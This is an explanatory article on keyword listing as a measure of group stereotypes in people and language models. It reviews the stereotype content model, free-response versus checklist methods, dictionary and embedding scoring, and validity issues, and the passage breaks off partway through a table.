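# Keyword listing as a measure of how groups are perceived, in people and in language models

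## What keyword listing is and where it came from

Keyword listing measures how people perceive a social group. A researcher names a group, such as nurses, and asks a respondent to write down the words that come to mind, such as "caring, tired, skilled". The researcher then analyses those words. Most research on how groups are perceived uses ratings instead, such as how warm nurses are on a scale from 1 to 5. Social psychologists have collected keyword lists since the 1930s, though for decades they seldom made much use of them. Since 2023, researchers have also asked language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for such lists to find out which stereotypes appear in their output.

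### Stereotypes and their dimensions

The journalist Walter Lippmann brought the word "stereotype" into social science in 1922, in *Public Opinion*, where he wrote of "pictures in our heads". Lippmann took these pictures to be false, but psychologists mostly no longer require a stereotype to be false. *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2024) uses a dictionary definition that covers any generalisation about the qualities of a group's members. In this sense, a stereotype is a characteristic that people associate with a group. It may be true or false, flattering or hostile, and a person can know it without believing it.

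A dimension is a topic that stereotypes can be about. "Friendly" and "unfriendly" are opposites on one dimension, Sociability. Two broad dimensions have dominated the research. Warmth is the perceived goodness of a group's intentions and includes Sociability and Morality. Competence is the group's perceived capacity to act on its intentions and includes Ability and Assertiveness. Of the three words about nurses, "caring" concerns Warmth, "skilled" concerns Competence, and "tired" concerns neither.

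The theory behind the two dimensions is the stereotype content model. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) argued that people who meet a stranger want to know whether the stranger means them well (Warmth) and can act on their intentions (Competence). The model pairs each of the four combinations of high and low Warmth and Competence with an emotion. Americans tend to see the middle class as warm and competent, and admire it. They see elderly people as warm but incompetent, and pity them; they see the rich as competent but cold, and envy them. They see welfare recipients as neither warm nor competent, and feel contempt for them. The model also predicts that people will see high-status groups as competent and groups that compete with the rest of society as cold. Ratings from nine samples supported these predictions, and many groups fell into the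 two mixed combinations. A compliment can therefore be part of a prejudice, as when people call the elderly sweet and assume they are no longer capable.

### Recognition and recall

In tests of the model, people rated groups on traits that the researchers had picked. *Groups' warmth is a personal matter* (Koch, Imhoff and colleagues, 2020), which Fiske wrote with her critics, sets out the objection that raters asked only about Warmth and Competence will describe groups in those terms. Their answers may be sincere, but they cannot show that people think in those terms unprompted.

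Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*, describe the difference with two terms from memory research, recognition and recall. In a recognition task, respondents rate or tick words the researcher supplies, while in a recall task they produce the words themselves. Someone who has never thought about how wealthy nurses are can still circle a 3 on a wealth scale, and researchers can't tell that 3 from a considered one in the data. Given a blank line instead, the same person would probably write about something else, perhaps "tired", a word that a questionnaire about Warmth and Competence would not include.

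Fixed response options can distort results in ways that researchers notice only once they remove the options. Nicolas and colleagues give an example from research on how people classify faces of mixed Black and White ancestry. Participants usually had to choose among "Black", "White" and "Multiracial". When researchers let participants write their own answers, some wrote "Hispanic" or "Middle Eastern", which the standard task did not offer.

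Recall also has a weakness, because omissions are ambiguous. Respondents who can give only a handful of words will leave out things they know well. A missing word shows that the idea did not come up, not that the respondent would deny it.

### From Katz and Braly to the analysis of free responses

The psychologists Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly carried out the classic study of stereotype content in 1933. They first collected people's own descriptions of ethnic and national groups from recall, but used them only to build a checklist of traits. Students then picked traits from the list and marked the five most typical of each group, and Katz and Braly analysed those choices. They concluded, as quoted by Fiske and colleagues, that the students agreed too closely for personal contact to be the whole explanation, so much of the prejudice had to be a public attitude towards the group's name.

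Checklists became popular, while free responses remained part of pilot work. Gallagher (2021), in *Causal Heterogeneity in Social Essentialism*, reviewed 107 papers that had used checklists to study stereotypes since 1933. Nearly half of the studies reused the Katz–Braly list, sometimes with changes. Its makers had described it as a list of racial characteristics, but researchers were by then applying checklists to many other kinds of group. Researchers who compiled or revised a list began by asking people for free descriptions in about 48% of cases, but they used these descriptions to build the checklist and left them out of the analysis. About a fifth of the studies let participants add words they thought were missing, but only two reported analyzing these additions.

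Researchers had good reasons to prefer the checklist. It is quick to fill in, and a fixed list lets them compare results across decades. Psychologists repeated the Katz–Braly study at Princeton about every twenty years, and Fiske and colleagues report that over the series the stereotypes mostly grew more favourable while the students agreed on them less. A checklist also leaves room for varied answers, since Gallagher points out that 84 words, the median length of the lists in her review, allow more than a septillion different selections. But it limits the topics people can raise, so a list with no words about health cannot reveal a stereotype about health. Lists also go out of date, and Gallagher cites researchers who suspect that old-fashioned words can make agreement among respondents look weaker than it is.

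A few psychologists did analyse the free responses themselves and found things the lists had missed. Marín, in *Stereotyping Hispanics*, asked 100 Anglo students to write down traits for seven ethnic and national groups. The traits differed from those an earlier study at the same university had obtained with the Katz–Braly technique. The two studies used different students, so the method may not explain all of the difference.

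In *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, Devine (1989) asked 40 White psychology students to list the contents of the cultural stereotype of Black Americans, regardless of whether they believed it. She avoided a checklist because its words would have given the students cues. Judges then sorted the answers into 16 categories. Devine took most of these from earlier checklist research, but added one for hostility and violence, which decades of checklist studies had left out. Every student mentioned aggression or crime, making this the most common theme. A limitation of this study, and of all work of this kind, is that the researcher chooses the categories even though participants choose their own words.

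Niemann, Rozelle and colleagues (1994), in *Use of Free Responses and Cluster Analysis to Determine Stereotypes*, compared free responses with checklists for ethnic and gender stereotypes. A large share of the free responses described physical appearance, and the responses also differed between men and women of the same ethnic group. But free responses were hard to work with in practice, because respondents used a great many different words, each only rarely.

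That difficulty largely explains why others did not follow. A count of identical words is of little use if one person writes "kind", another "nice" and a third "good-hearted". Somebody has to decide which words belong together, and if 400 people each list six words for six groups, there are 14,400 answers to sort. According to Nicolas and colleagues, human coders are often prohibitively expensive at that scale, and their codes reflect the researcher's instructions. Software later made it practical to sort the answers by matching them against prepared word lists or comparing the meanings of words numerically. Nicolas and colleagues used such tools in 2022 to build the spontaneous stereotype content model, a taxonomy of the topics that people bring up when nobody has suggested any.

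### What "spontaneous" means

Nicolas and colleagues use "spontaneous" in that name to mean that the researcher does not supply the topics. A respondent may write "warm", for example, even though the task never mentioned Warmth. The respondent still knows that the task is to describe a group, has time to think, and can choose to leave a word out. Keyword listing therefore does not test automatic thought, which happens without intention and which people cannot easily stop.

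Devine's experiments show how much people can deliberately choose what they list. When she asked for the cultural stereotype, students who scored high on a prejudice questionnaire and students who scored low wrote much the same things. In a later experiment she asked participants to list thoughts about Black Americans, and only the less prejudiced participants replaced stereotypical thoughts with thoughts about equality or denials of the stereotype. Devine warned that her free-response task involved controlled processes and might reveal little about automatic ones.

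Niemann and colleagues, however, suggest that free responses may involve more automatic processing than checklists. In their data, the words in a free response depended on one another more than the choices on a checklist did, as if one word brought to mind others from the same mental picture. This evidence is indirect, because they measured which words occurred together and did not test whether respondents could have held them back. Their suggestion is also compatible with Devine's warning, since a free response could be more automatic than a ticked box and still be mostly deliberate.

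Koch and colleagues use "spontaneous" in yet another sense. Their participants rate how similar two groups are, for example doctors and bankers, and decide for themselves in what respect to compare them. The participants choose the topic, as in keyword listing, but they give no keyword that would reveal it. To identify it, the researchers had to bring in new raters and more than twenty scales of their own.

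Averaging keywords over many respondents can hide a dimension that people use but disagree about. Earlier similarity studies had suggested that people sort groups by status and by how conservative or progressive they are, and hardly by Warmth. Koch and colleagues found that people do use Warmth, but they tend to see groups that resemble themselves as warmer, so their disagreements about which groups are warm had cancelled out in the averages.

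### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge any measure, including keyword listing, by two properties. One is reliability, which means that the measure gives much the same result when someone repeats it or when a different person does the scoring. In Devine's study, two judges sorted the answers independently and agreed on 88% of their classifications.

Validity is the extent to which an instrument measures what its users think it measures. Researchers check it in several ways.

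- **Convergent validity** is agreement with other measures of the same thing. Fraser and colleagues compared adjectives about ten occupations with ratings from the same respondents, and the two generally matched. Assertiveness was an exception, with a rank correlation of only 0.53 (1 would mean an identical order). Farmers came last on Assertiveness in the ratings and second from the top in the adjectives.
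- **Discriminant validity** is the absence of a strong link to things that the measure is supposed to leave out. A list of cultural stereotypes should reflect what a person knows, whatever that person's own prejudice, and the judges in Devine's study could not reliably tell from a list whether its writer was high or low in prejudice.
- **Predictive validity** is the ability to predict something else of interest. Nicolas and colleagues predicted people's attitudes towards groups better when they added free responses to rating scales than when they used the scales alone.

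Some of these examples are weaker than they look because their samples are small. With ten occupations, misplacing just one can change a correlation considerably. Devine compared groups of 21 and 19 students, so even a gap of 25 percentage points in how many mentioned athletic ability was not statistically significant. Her result rules out a very large difference between the two groups but not a moderate one.

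### Language models as respondents

A language model generates text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every option in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When a model lists keywords, each one therefore depends on the words before it, and the same request can produce a different list on the next run.

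Developers first train a model to continue text from very large collections of writing, which produces a base model. Given the words "Nurses are", a base model will complete the sentence in a way that resembles its training text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because a page of questions is also a plausible piece of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, which turns it into a chat model. Fraser and colleagues used a chat model, ChatGPT, when they requested the adjectives that people in North America use to describe each occupation. Researchers can ask a chat model for keywords in nearly the same words they would use with a human respondent, while a base model needs an unfinished text that a list of keywords would naturally complete. However, a chat model's keywords reflect its developers' later decisions about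 which answers are acceptable, as well as the text it was trained on.

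## How people are asked for keywords

Researchers who ask people for keywords make several choices that can change the words people give. Most of these choices appear in the four studies behind the spontaneous stereotype content model, in which Nicolas and colleagues collected keywords from 1,470 online workers and varied the design each time.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
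| Respondents | 400 | 250 | 402 | 418 |
| Groups in the study | 43 | 87 | 87 | 72 |
| Groups per respondent | 6 | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Words per group from each respondent | 6 | 1, asked twice | 3 | 4 |
| Told to hurry | no | yes | no | no |
| Words per group in total | about 335 | about 170 | about 83 | about 70 |

The last row follows from the others if nobody left a blank. Each person saw only a few randomly chosen groups because people get bored in long surveys and give worse answers. This means a single group's results can rest on few respondents. In Study 4, only about 17 people described each group, which is enough to study patterns across 72 groups but not to say much about any one of them.

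### Choosing the groups

Researchers who pick the groups themselves may pick ones that suit their theory. Fiske and colleagues raised this objection to their own early work, in which they had chosen 17 groups by judgment. They then asked 31 people in Massachusetts to name eight to sixteen types of people that society sorts into groups. Black people came up most often, in 74% of the answers, followed by Hispanics and rich people (45% each) and poor people (42%). The question gave ethnicity, race, gender, occupation and ability as examples, so it was not entirely neutral. The researchers also added some groups to the final list of 23 for theoretical reasons, such as feminists, whom nobody had named.

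Nicolas and colleagues took their groups from similar earlier studies and kept the labels that respondents had used most. Study 1 covered the 43 groups that the most people had named, including CEOs, vegans, drug addicts and undocumented immigrants. Study 2 added less common answers, such as celebrities and libertarians. Averages over such a list describe how people see the groups that society talks about, not a random sample of all groups. Other researchers study a single kind of group, as in *Spontaneous Stereotypes About Individuals With Mental Illnesses* (2026).

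A label can also be too broad. In the early work of Fiske and colleagues, "Blacks" scored in the middle on both Warmth and Competence. The researchers suspected that respondents were averaging two different images, so they replaced the label with "Black professionals" and "poor Blacks". In keyword listing, too broad a label could produce a list that mixes words about two kinds of people without showing which words describe which kind.

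### The wording and whose view it asks for

Nicolas and colleagues asked respondents for "any characteristics, traits, or descriptions" that came to mind. They requested single words where possible and two words at most, such as an adjective and a noun. They promised complete anonymity and told respondents that they need not believe the words were accurate.

The limit of one or two words makes the answers easier to code and gives fluent and terse writers the same space. But it also removes qualifications. Someone who thinks lawyers are honest with clients and ruthless with everyone else has to write "honest", "ruthless" or both.

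Telling people that they need not believe their answers is different from asking what society thinks. Devine asked directly for the cultural stereotype. Fiske and colleagues told raters to report "how you think they are viewed by others", both to measure cultural stereotypes and to make people less worried about giving unacceptable answers. The wording in the 2022 studies lets respondents write their own view, society's view or a mixture, and researchers cannot tell afterwards which they wrote. On the rating scales in the same studies, respondents were asked how society views each group. When keywords and ratings disagree, part of the difference may therefore come from the question rather than the answer format.

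Earlier tasks in a survey can also affect which keywords respondents list. In Studies 1 and 3, respondents listed keywords before they saw any scales, so the scales could not suggest topics to them. In Study 4, they first rated how far they would prioritise each group for early Covid vaccination, psychological counselling and protection from unfair immigration stops, among other things. These ratings brought up health, emotions and foreignness before anyone wrote a keyword, so Study 4 is a weaker test of what people think of unprompted.

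An experiment in *STEREONET* (Liu, Lupyan and Bai, 2025) suggests that a short task can have such an influence. In it, 93 Americans justified 15 odd comparisons, such as why women would be a Lamborghini if they were a vehicle, and then listed the first five adjectives that came to mind about women. Respondents whose comparisons used things that people associate with athletes listed more words about competence than those whose comparisons nearly all used common associations with women, such as wine and harps. Comparisons chosen at random made no significant difference. Each version had only 31 respondents, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

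### The number of words and the time allowed

In Study 1, Nicolas and colleagues looked at where in the list of six each kind of word appeared. With each further word, the odds that it concerned Ability fell by about 10%, and the odds that it concerned Sociability rose by about 7%. By sixth place, the odds of an Ability word were roughly 40% lower than in first place, and the odds of a Sociability word were roughly 40% higher. Status words also became rarer, while words about Morality, Assertiveness and Beliefs (political and religious outlook) stayed about as common throughout the list.

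In Study 2, respondents gave one word as quickly as they could, and the software recorded the time until they first pressed a key. Ability words took 2.93 seconds on average, Sociability words 3.11 and Morality words 3.14. These differences are under a quarter of a second, and their statistical significance partly depended on how the researchers modelled the times. They are in the same direction as the order of words in Study 1.

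The number of words requested can therefore change which dimension looks most important:

| Share of all keywords | Study 1 (six words) | Study 2 (one fast word) |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 18.5% | 15.3% |
| Sociability | 16.2% | 11.6% |
| Ability | 15.7% | 18.0% |
| Assertiveness | 14.1% | 13.1% |
| Status | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Beliefs | 4.2% | 7.0% |

When people list six words, Sociability and Ability are about equally common. When they give one word quickly, as in Study 2, Ability is about one and a half times as common as Sociability and ranks first overall. Study 2 also differed in hurrying its respondents and covering twice as many groups. Beliefs became more common in Study 2, which may be due to the new groups, such as libertarians, since words of that kind were no more frequent at the start of a list than at the end. Study 3 asked for three words about the same 87 groups, without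 time pressure, and its results fell between those of the other two studies. This fits the explanation that longer lists contain more Sociability words, but none of the four studies changed only the number of words.

Why Ability comes first is less clear. People may retrieve it from memory sooner, or, as Nicolas and colleagues suggest, some labels may already contain an answer. "Rich", "poor" and "homeless" describe a person's circumstances, so a respondent can start with "wealthy" or "needy" almost by repeating the label. The researchers found little sign that people hesitate to write words about Warmth because these seem more judgmental, since negative words did not generally come later than positive ones. In a further study in Spain and Colombia, most results matched the American ones, but Ability words were no more common early in the list than late. The early appearance of Ability may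 therefore depend on the language, the culture or the groups.

The words people list early for a group can also differ from those they list most often. Respondents used more Warmth words than Competence words for White people and Catholics, but the Competence words tended to come sooner. The pattern was reversed for Hispanic people and atheists. Analysing only the first word could therefore lead to a different conclusion about these groups than analysing the whole list.

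Asking for a longer list captures ideas that come to mind slowly, but a respondent who has only two ideas and is asked for six keywords must come up with four more.

### What people leave out

Researchers promise anonymity because they expect people to hide views that others would find offensive. *Stereotyping by Omission* (Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues, 2012) found that people mostly do this by leaving things out, not by lying. In one experiment, 207 students read about a fellow student called Pat. In one version, Pat made intelligent comments but treated others unkindly. The students then described Pat in two or three sentences, as if to themselves, to a close friend or to a few casual acquaintances. Judges scored how much each description left out about Pat's warmth, from 1 to 6. The average was 2.23 when students wrote for themselves and 3.56 when they wrote for acquaintances, though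 both sets of descriptions said about as much about Pat's competence. When Pat was kind but unintelligent, the students left out competence instead. The audience made no significant difference when Pat was good in both respects or bad in both, perhaps because students had no mix of good and bad traits to choose from.

The same researchers looked for this pattern in stereotypes of groups. They repeated the Katz–Braly checklist study with 135 Princeton students between 2000 and 2007 and compared the results with those from 1932, 1950 and 1967. On a scale from −2 to 2, the words that students chose in 1932 scored −1.73 on warmth for Turks and −1.27 on competence for African Americans. In the new study both scores were exactly zero, because the most popular words for Turks no longer included any about warmth, and those for African Americans no longer included any about competence, whether negative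 ("ignorant") or positive ("intelligent").

Bergsieker and colleagues interpret this as people leaving out negative words because of growing social pressure not to sound prejudiced. The data also fit a real decline in the stereotypes, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not test whether social pressure caused the change. They did rule out the possibility that people left out negative words only because they were limited to five. Other students rated the same groups on scales, which had no such limit, and the ratings were again neutral on these dimensions.

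Omission is a particular problem for keyword listing because a dimension's representativeness is its share of the words listed. If respondents think of "stupid" but don't write it, Ability looks less important to their picture of the group than it is. With a rating scale, respondents are at least asked about Ability directly, although they can still answer dishonestly.

Nicolas and colleagues looked for signs of such self-censorship and found none. The keywords were close to neutral on average, and they made the groups look less warm than the rating scales did. These checks would probably reveal widespread flattery, but not a respondent who drops "stupid" and writes "young" instead, because omission also produces neutral averages. The finding that negative words did not come later has the same limitation, since it concerns only the words people wrote. The researchers recommend that future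 studies vary the instructions and account for how much respondents want to appear unprejudiced.

Anonymity may not solve the problem either. Bergsieker and colleagues decided against varying the audience for descriptions of ethnic and national groups, partly because many people do not want to seem prejudiced even to themselves. Social pressure also depends on which group people are describing. Americans openly speak ill of drug addicts and welfare recipients, but few would speak ill of elderly or disabled people. Harsher keywords for one group than for another may partly reflect which group people feel free to insult.

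### Effort and online samples

Thinking of a word takes more effort than ticking a box, and some respondents do not make that effort. Answers in Study 1 that matched no dimension included "1234" and "meow". There were apparently too few such answers to matter much, since the results hardly changed when Nicolas and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check.

More recently, respondents have been able to use chatbots to write their answers. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed users of a popular online platform for research participants, and 34% said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. They also compared answers people wrote before ChatGPT existed with answers from language models. The models' answers were more like one another and more positive, especially when they described social groups in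 response to sensitive questions. The 2022 studies appeared before ChatGPT, but later keyword lists may be affected. This matters most when researchers compare people with models, because model-written answers in the human sample would make the two look more similar than they are. Speeded tasks were designed for a different purpose, but there is now another reason to use them, because respondents who must give one word within seconds have little time to consult a chatbot.

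Online samples also differ from the general population. Respondents in the four 2022 studies were 33 to 36 years old on average, and about 70% to 80% were White. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), only 6% of the 97 participants were over 45. Asking for society's view does not remove this bias, because younger and older respondents may have different ideas of what society thinks.

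### Other ways of asking

People can also describe a group indirectly. Liu and colleagues asked 628 Americans questions of the form "If X were a Y, what Y would it be?" for 100 groups, where Y was an animal, a job, a sport, a colour, a drink, a vehicle, a musical instrument or an academic subject. They told people to think of what an average American might say, and each person answered about 60 questions in roughly 15 minutes. 98% of the answers were usable, and many people gave the same ones. When asked for a drink, 30% of people chose champagne for rich people, 22% chose beer for the working class and 31% chose water for the lower class.

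This method might avoid some self-censorship, since "water" is easier to write than "poor" or "worthless". But it does not show which topics come to mind, because the researcher supplies the topic. The meaning of an answer is also often unclear, since "water" could stand for poverty, plainness or necessity. To interpret the answers, Liu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 rate the groups and the answers on warmth and competence, after checking that its ratings of occupations closely matched people's. Groups rated higher on a dimension tended to have answers rated higher on it too, but the link weakened as the researchers included less typical answers. The comparisons therefore overlap with ordinary stereotypes but also contain a good deal that the two scales do not measure.

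Researchers can also drop the word limit. In *Beyond trait summaries*, 1,721 people from representative US samples freely described the images that groups brought to mind, including how members look, act, think and feel. In this format, a participant can describe a nurse hurrying down a corridor at the end of a night shift, whereas a keyword list would have only "tired".

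## How keywords are turned into scores

Researchers turn keywords into scores by assigning each word to a dimension and counting the words in each. In their 2022 studies, Nicolas and colleagues first cleaned the answers by converting them to lower case, removing symbols and reducing each word to its basic form (lemmatising), so that "Doctors" became "doctor". Software then looked up every word in stereotype dictionaries, which are lists of words that researchers have already assigned to dimensions. For each of 14 dimensions, it recorded a 1 if that dimension's dictionary contained the word and a 0 if it did not.

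A word that appears in more than one dictionary counts towards each corresponding dimension. This is why the shares of the 14 dimensions in Study 1, together with the share of unmatched words, add up to about 123%.

### Building the dictionaries

Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021) describe how they made these lists in *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*. They first searched earlier research for words that psychologists had used to measure Sociability, Morality, Ability, Assertiveness, Status, and political and religious beliefs. They then added any missing opposites, which older general-purpose dictionaries often lacked. One popular dictionary of words about affiliation includes "friend" but not "enemy", so it would miss much of what people write about disliked groups.

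The search produced 341 seed words. Many had several meanings, so the researchers chose the relevant meanings from WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words and links them to synonyms, opposites and other related words. They kept 455 senses that two researchers had independently agreed on.

In a survey, 201 Americans each gave ten words for five of 20 groups, and only 20% of their answers were among the seed words. The seed list contained "thief", for instance, but not "robber". The researchers therefore used software to add words that WordNet links to the seeds. They also looked through the answers that still had no match, identified further topics and expanded those in the same way. This produced 14,449 words in 28 dictionaries, which the 2022 studies grouped into 14 dimensions.

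The expanded dictionaries covered 77% of the answers in the same survey, but this test was somewhat circular because the researchers had used those answers to find missing topics. Coverage was 84% in a new sample of 251 people describing the same 20 groups. The 2022 studies are a better test because they included many more groups, and coverage was still 86% in Study 1 and 85% in Study 2.

The dictionaries have uneven numbers of low and high words. The Morality dictionary has 1,865 words for the low end, such as "thief", and 477 for the high end. The Health dictionary has 1,432 low words and 39 high ones. This may be because English has more words for vices and diseases than for virtues and good health. But if the expansion found unusual words for vice more reliably than unusual words for virtue, Morality scores would be too low.

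### Reliability and validity of the dictionaries

Nicolas and colleagues tested whether the words in each dictionary belong together by comparing their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning. Software calculates it from the contexts in which the word occurs in a very large collection of text, so words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. Cosine similarity measures how alike two embeddings are, up to a maximum of 1. It averaged 0.177 for pairs of words from the same dictionary and 0.097 for pairs from different dictionaries. This is a clear difference, although words within a dictionary are still not very similar.

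The researchers also calculated Cronbach's alpha, a common index of whether the items in a test measure the same thing, and it was above 0.9 for most dictionaries. This is weak evidence that the words in a dictionary measure the same thing, because alpha rises with the number of items and most dictionaries contain hundreds of words. Words from different dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.097, and by the standard formula, 500 words with that average similarity would have an alpha of 0.98.

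Tests against human judgment are more informative. In one, 245 people saw six random words from a dictionary and rated from 1 to 6 how well the words fitted each of 12 topics. The intended topic had the highest average rating for all 12 dictionaries. Words from the Ability dictionary, for example, scored 3.77 for ability and 2.73 for morality. The Sociability and Assertiveness words seemed to fit emotions nearly as well as they fitted their own topics.

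The dictionaries did less well at detecting whether a description was high or low on a dimension. In the sample of 251, the direction of a person's keywords about a group correlated with that person's rating of the group at 0.36 for Warmth and 0.30 for Competence. Keywords and ratings measure partly different things, so these figures don't show how often the dictionaries were wrong. In another test, two people read 500 newspaper obituaries and rated the person described in each. Their ratings correlated with the dictionary scores at between 0.24 (Status) and 0.39 (Ability) on every dimension except Beliefs. There the correlation was 0.09 and not statistically significant, even though the two readers agreed with each other more on Beliefs than on any other dimension. The researchers suggest that the obituaries contained too few words about beliefs.

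Mohammad (2025), in *Words of Warmth*, criticises the automatic expansion because near-synonyms, such as "skinny" and "slender", can give very different impressions of a person. A word added by expansion may therefore not have the same associations as its seed word. Mohammad also cites the 2024 study by Fraser and colleagues, which found that the expanded dictionaries did not capture Warmth and Competence well.

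### The four scores

Once the words are matched, the calculations are simple. Suppose a respondent lists *n* keywords, and *m* of them belong to a given dimension.

- **Representativeness** = *m* ÷ *n*.
- **Direction** = the sum of the *m* words' direction codes ÷ *m*. The code is +1 for a word at the high end of the dimension, −1 for one at the low end and 0 for one in between.
- **Valence** = the sum of the words' valence scores ÷ the number of words scored. Each score runs from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Researchers can calculate valence for the whole list or for one dimension.
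- **Coverage** = the number of keywords found in at least one dictionary ÷ *n*.

Nicolas and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a respondent who describes a group as "friendly, religious, liberal".

| Keyword | Dimension | Direction | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | Sociability | +1 | 0.73 |
| religious | Beliefs | +1 | −0.03 |
| liberal | Beliefs | −1 | 0.10 |

All three words are in a dictionary, so coverage is 100%. Sociability has a representativeness of 1/3 and a direction of +1. Beliefs has a representativeness of 2/3, which makes it the main topic of the list, but its direction is (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0. Its valence is (−0.03 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.035, also close to neutral.

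"Religious" and "liberal" cancel out to a direction of 0 only because the scheme places religion and politics on a single line, from secular and liberal (low) to religious and conservative (high). The 0 suggests that the respondent sees the group as moderate in its beliefs, although neither word means that and people can be both religious and liberal. The seed words "Christian", "Muslim" and "Jewish" are all at the high end, along with "conservative" and "Republican", so a respondent who writes "Jewish" and "Democrat" would also get a 0.

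Opposite views can also cancel out in an average over respondents, as they did for Warmth in the early similarity studies. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the shares of high and low words separately. They can also score politics and religion separately, since the 2021 dictionaries have a list for each. A keyword list with no Beliefs words has no direction on Beliefs, so the researchers treat the value as missing.

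Direction can also depend on very few words. Study 4 collected about 70 keywords per group. If 4% to 7% of them concern Beliefs, as in Studies 1 and 2, a typical group's direction on Beliefs is based on three to five words.

Representativeness has its own weakness. It is a share, so one dimension's score can rise only if another's falls. A respondent who lists "caring" and "kind" for nurses gives Warmth a share of 100%. If they also list "tired" and "underpaid", that share falls to 50%, even though their view of nurses' warmth has not changed.

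### Valence and direction

In Study 1, direction and valence were strongly correlated (above 0.73) for Sociability, Morality, Ability and Status, since calling someone friendly, honest, clever or successful is usually a compliment. The correlation was only 0.41 for Assertiveness, where both "confident" and "aggressive" are at the high end, and close to zero for Beliefs.

Nicolas and colleagues took the valence scores from existing sentiment dictionaries, and they warn that such tools are often developed on other kinds of text, such as product reviews. The scores can also miss differences that matter for stereotypes. For example, "unfortunate" (−0.97) and "perverted" (−0.96) are scored as almost equally negative, but people who call a group unfortunate probably pity its members, while people who call them perverted condemn them. An average valence cannot distinguish pity from contempt, which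 the stereotype content model treats as responses to quite different stereotypes.

### Words with several senses and words in no dictionary

The researchers chose particular senses of words when they built the dictionaries, but the software matches keywords only by spelling. "Cold" is a seed word for low Sociability, but someone who writes it about homeless people may well mean that they sleep outdoors in winter. The Morality dictionary contains "setup", meaning a trick to get an innocent person blamed, but the word more often means an arrangement of equipment. When a word had several senses in a dictionary, Nicolas and colleagues averaged direction and valence over them, so the scores blend those senses rather than reflect the one the respondent intended.

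Matching is also all or nothing. "Sociable" and "extroverted" each count as one full Sociability word, although "extroverted" is a less typical example and also relates to Assertiveness. In longer texts, negation and sarcasm also cause errors in word counts, but lists of single words mostly avoid that problem.

About 14% of the keywords in Study 1 were in no dictionary. Some were nonsense, but "Mr. Rogers" is informative about how the respondent sees the group, because Fred Rogers was an American children's television presenter famous for his kindness. Leaving out such answers does little harm if they are spread evenly over groups and topics, but more if one group attracts names, slang or cultural references that the dictionaries lack. Reporting coverage for each group as well as overall is therefore useful.

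A longer word list will match more keywords, including some that it assigns to the wrong dimension, so high coverage does not mean that the coding is correct.

### Sorting keywords by their embeddings

A dictionary can only detect the topics its makers included. To check whether they had missed any, Nicolas and colleagues also grouped the keywords from Study 1 without using a dictionary. They took all words that respondents had given at least five times and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. The k-means algorithm then divided the words into clusters, assigning each word to the one with the nearest centre.

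The researchers had to choose the number of clusters in advance, and they settled on 40 after comparing several statistical criteria. Two researchers then looked at the most central words in each cluster, independently gave it one or two labels, and agreed on a final version. Eight clusters concerned Morality, seven Sociability, six Assertiveness and five Ability, and there were also clusters for Health, Appearance, Deviance (how unusual a group seems) and Emotion. This supports the dictionaries' list of topics, since the software formed the clusters without being given any topics.

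The method still involves a good deal of human judgment. The researchers who labelled the clusters already knew which dimensions they might find. Some clusters mixed two topics, and two had no recognisable topic. In one of those two, the software had grouped "break", "open" and "broke" by their physical senses, although a respondent who calls people "broke" means they have no money. The analysis also left out rare words and so covered only about 74% of the answers.

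The number of clusters can be hard to justify too. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) clustered keywords from ChatGPT and found that most criteria favoured either 2 clusters or 59. They chose 59 to preserve the variety of topics, but some of the resulting clusters grouped words by spelling, such as those beginning with "un", rather than by meaning.

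Researchers can also use embeddings to measure how close each keyword is to a dimension chosen in advance. In Study 3, Nicolas and colleagues averaged the embeddings of typical words for each dimension, with equal numbers from the high and low ends, and measured how similar each keyword was to that average. This gives each keyword a graded score instead of a dictionary's yes or no, and it works for words that no dictionary contains.

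But the degrees are hard to interpret. In the example above, "friendly" has a similarity of 0.73 to Sociability but also 0.59 to Beliefs, with which it has no obvious connection. Across Study 3, the average similarity was 0.473 for Ability, 0.463 for Morality and 0.413 for Beliefs. With the dictionaries, Ability and Morality each had more than twice as many words as Beliefs. The similarity scores gave a broadly similar ranking, but they do not measure what share of people's descriptions a dimension makes up.

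A more serious problem is that embeddings carry the biases of the text they were calculated from. Nicolas and colleagues found that words such as "gay" can be fairly close to Morality, probably because people on the internet often discuss such groups in moralising terms. A respondent who writes "gay" as a plain description would then seem to have made a moral judgment. The researchers think the dictionaries are less prone to this, though not free of it.

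Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, also used embeddings to measure direction. They averaged the seed words for warm, cold, competent and incompetent, and used the four averages to define two axes on which they could place any word. The axes agreed with the expanded dictionaries on whether a word was high or low in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the embeddings. Since software had compiled most of those dictionaries, this shows that two automatic methods largely agree but doesn't establish that either is right.

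They then placed 24 groups on the axes, using words that paid online workers had supplied as stereotypes. Sixteen landed in the quadrant expected from earlier surveys, compared with about six expected by chance. Some of the misses were reasonable. For example, the surveys found that people see men as competent but cold. The words for "gentlemen", however, included "polite" and "considerate", and the method placed gentlemen higher on warmth. The researchers had to remove words that named a demographic group, such as "black" and "white", because of racial bias in the embeddings.

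### Respondents who code their own words

Respondents know what they meant by a keyword such as "cold", so in Study 3 Nicolas and colleagues showed them their own keywords again and asked them to choose the category that best fitted what they had meant. The options were "No match" and the high and low ends of six dimensions, such as "Trustworthy/Honest" and "Untrustworthy/Immoral".

| Share of all keywords | Dictionaries (Studies 1 and 2) | Respondents' own coding (Study 3) |
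|---|---|---|
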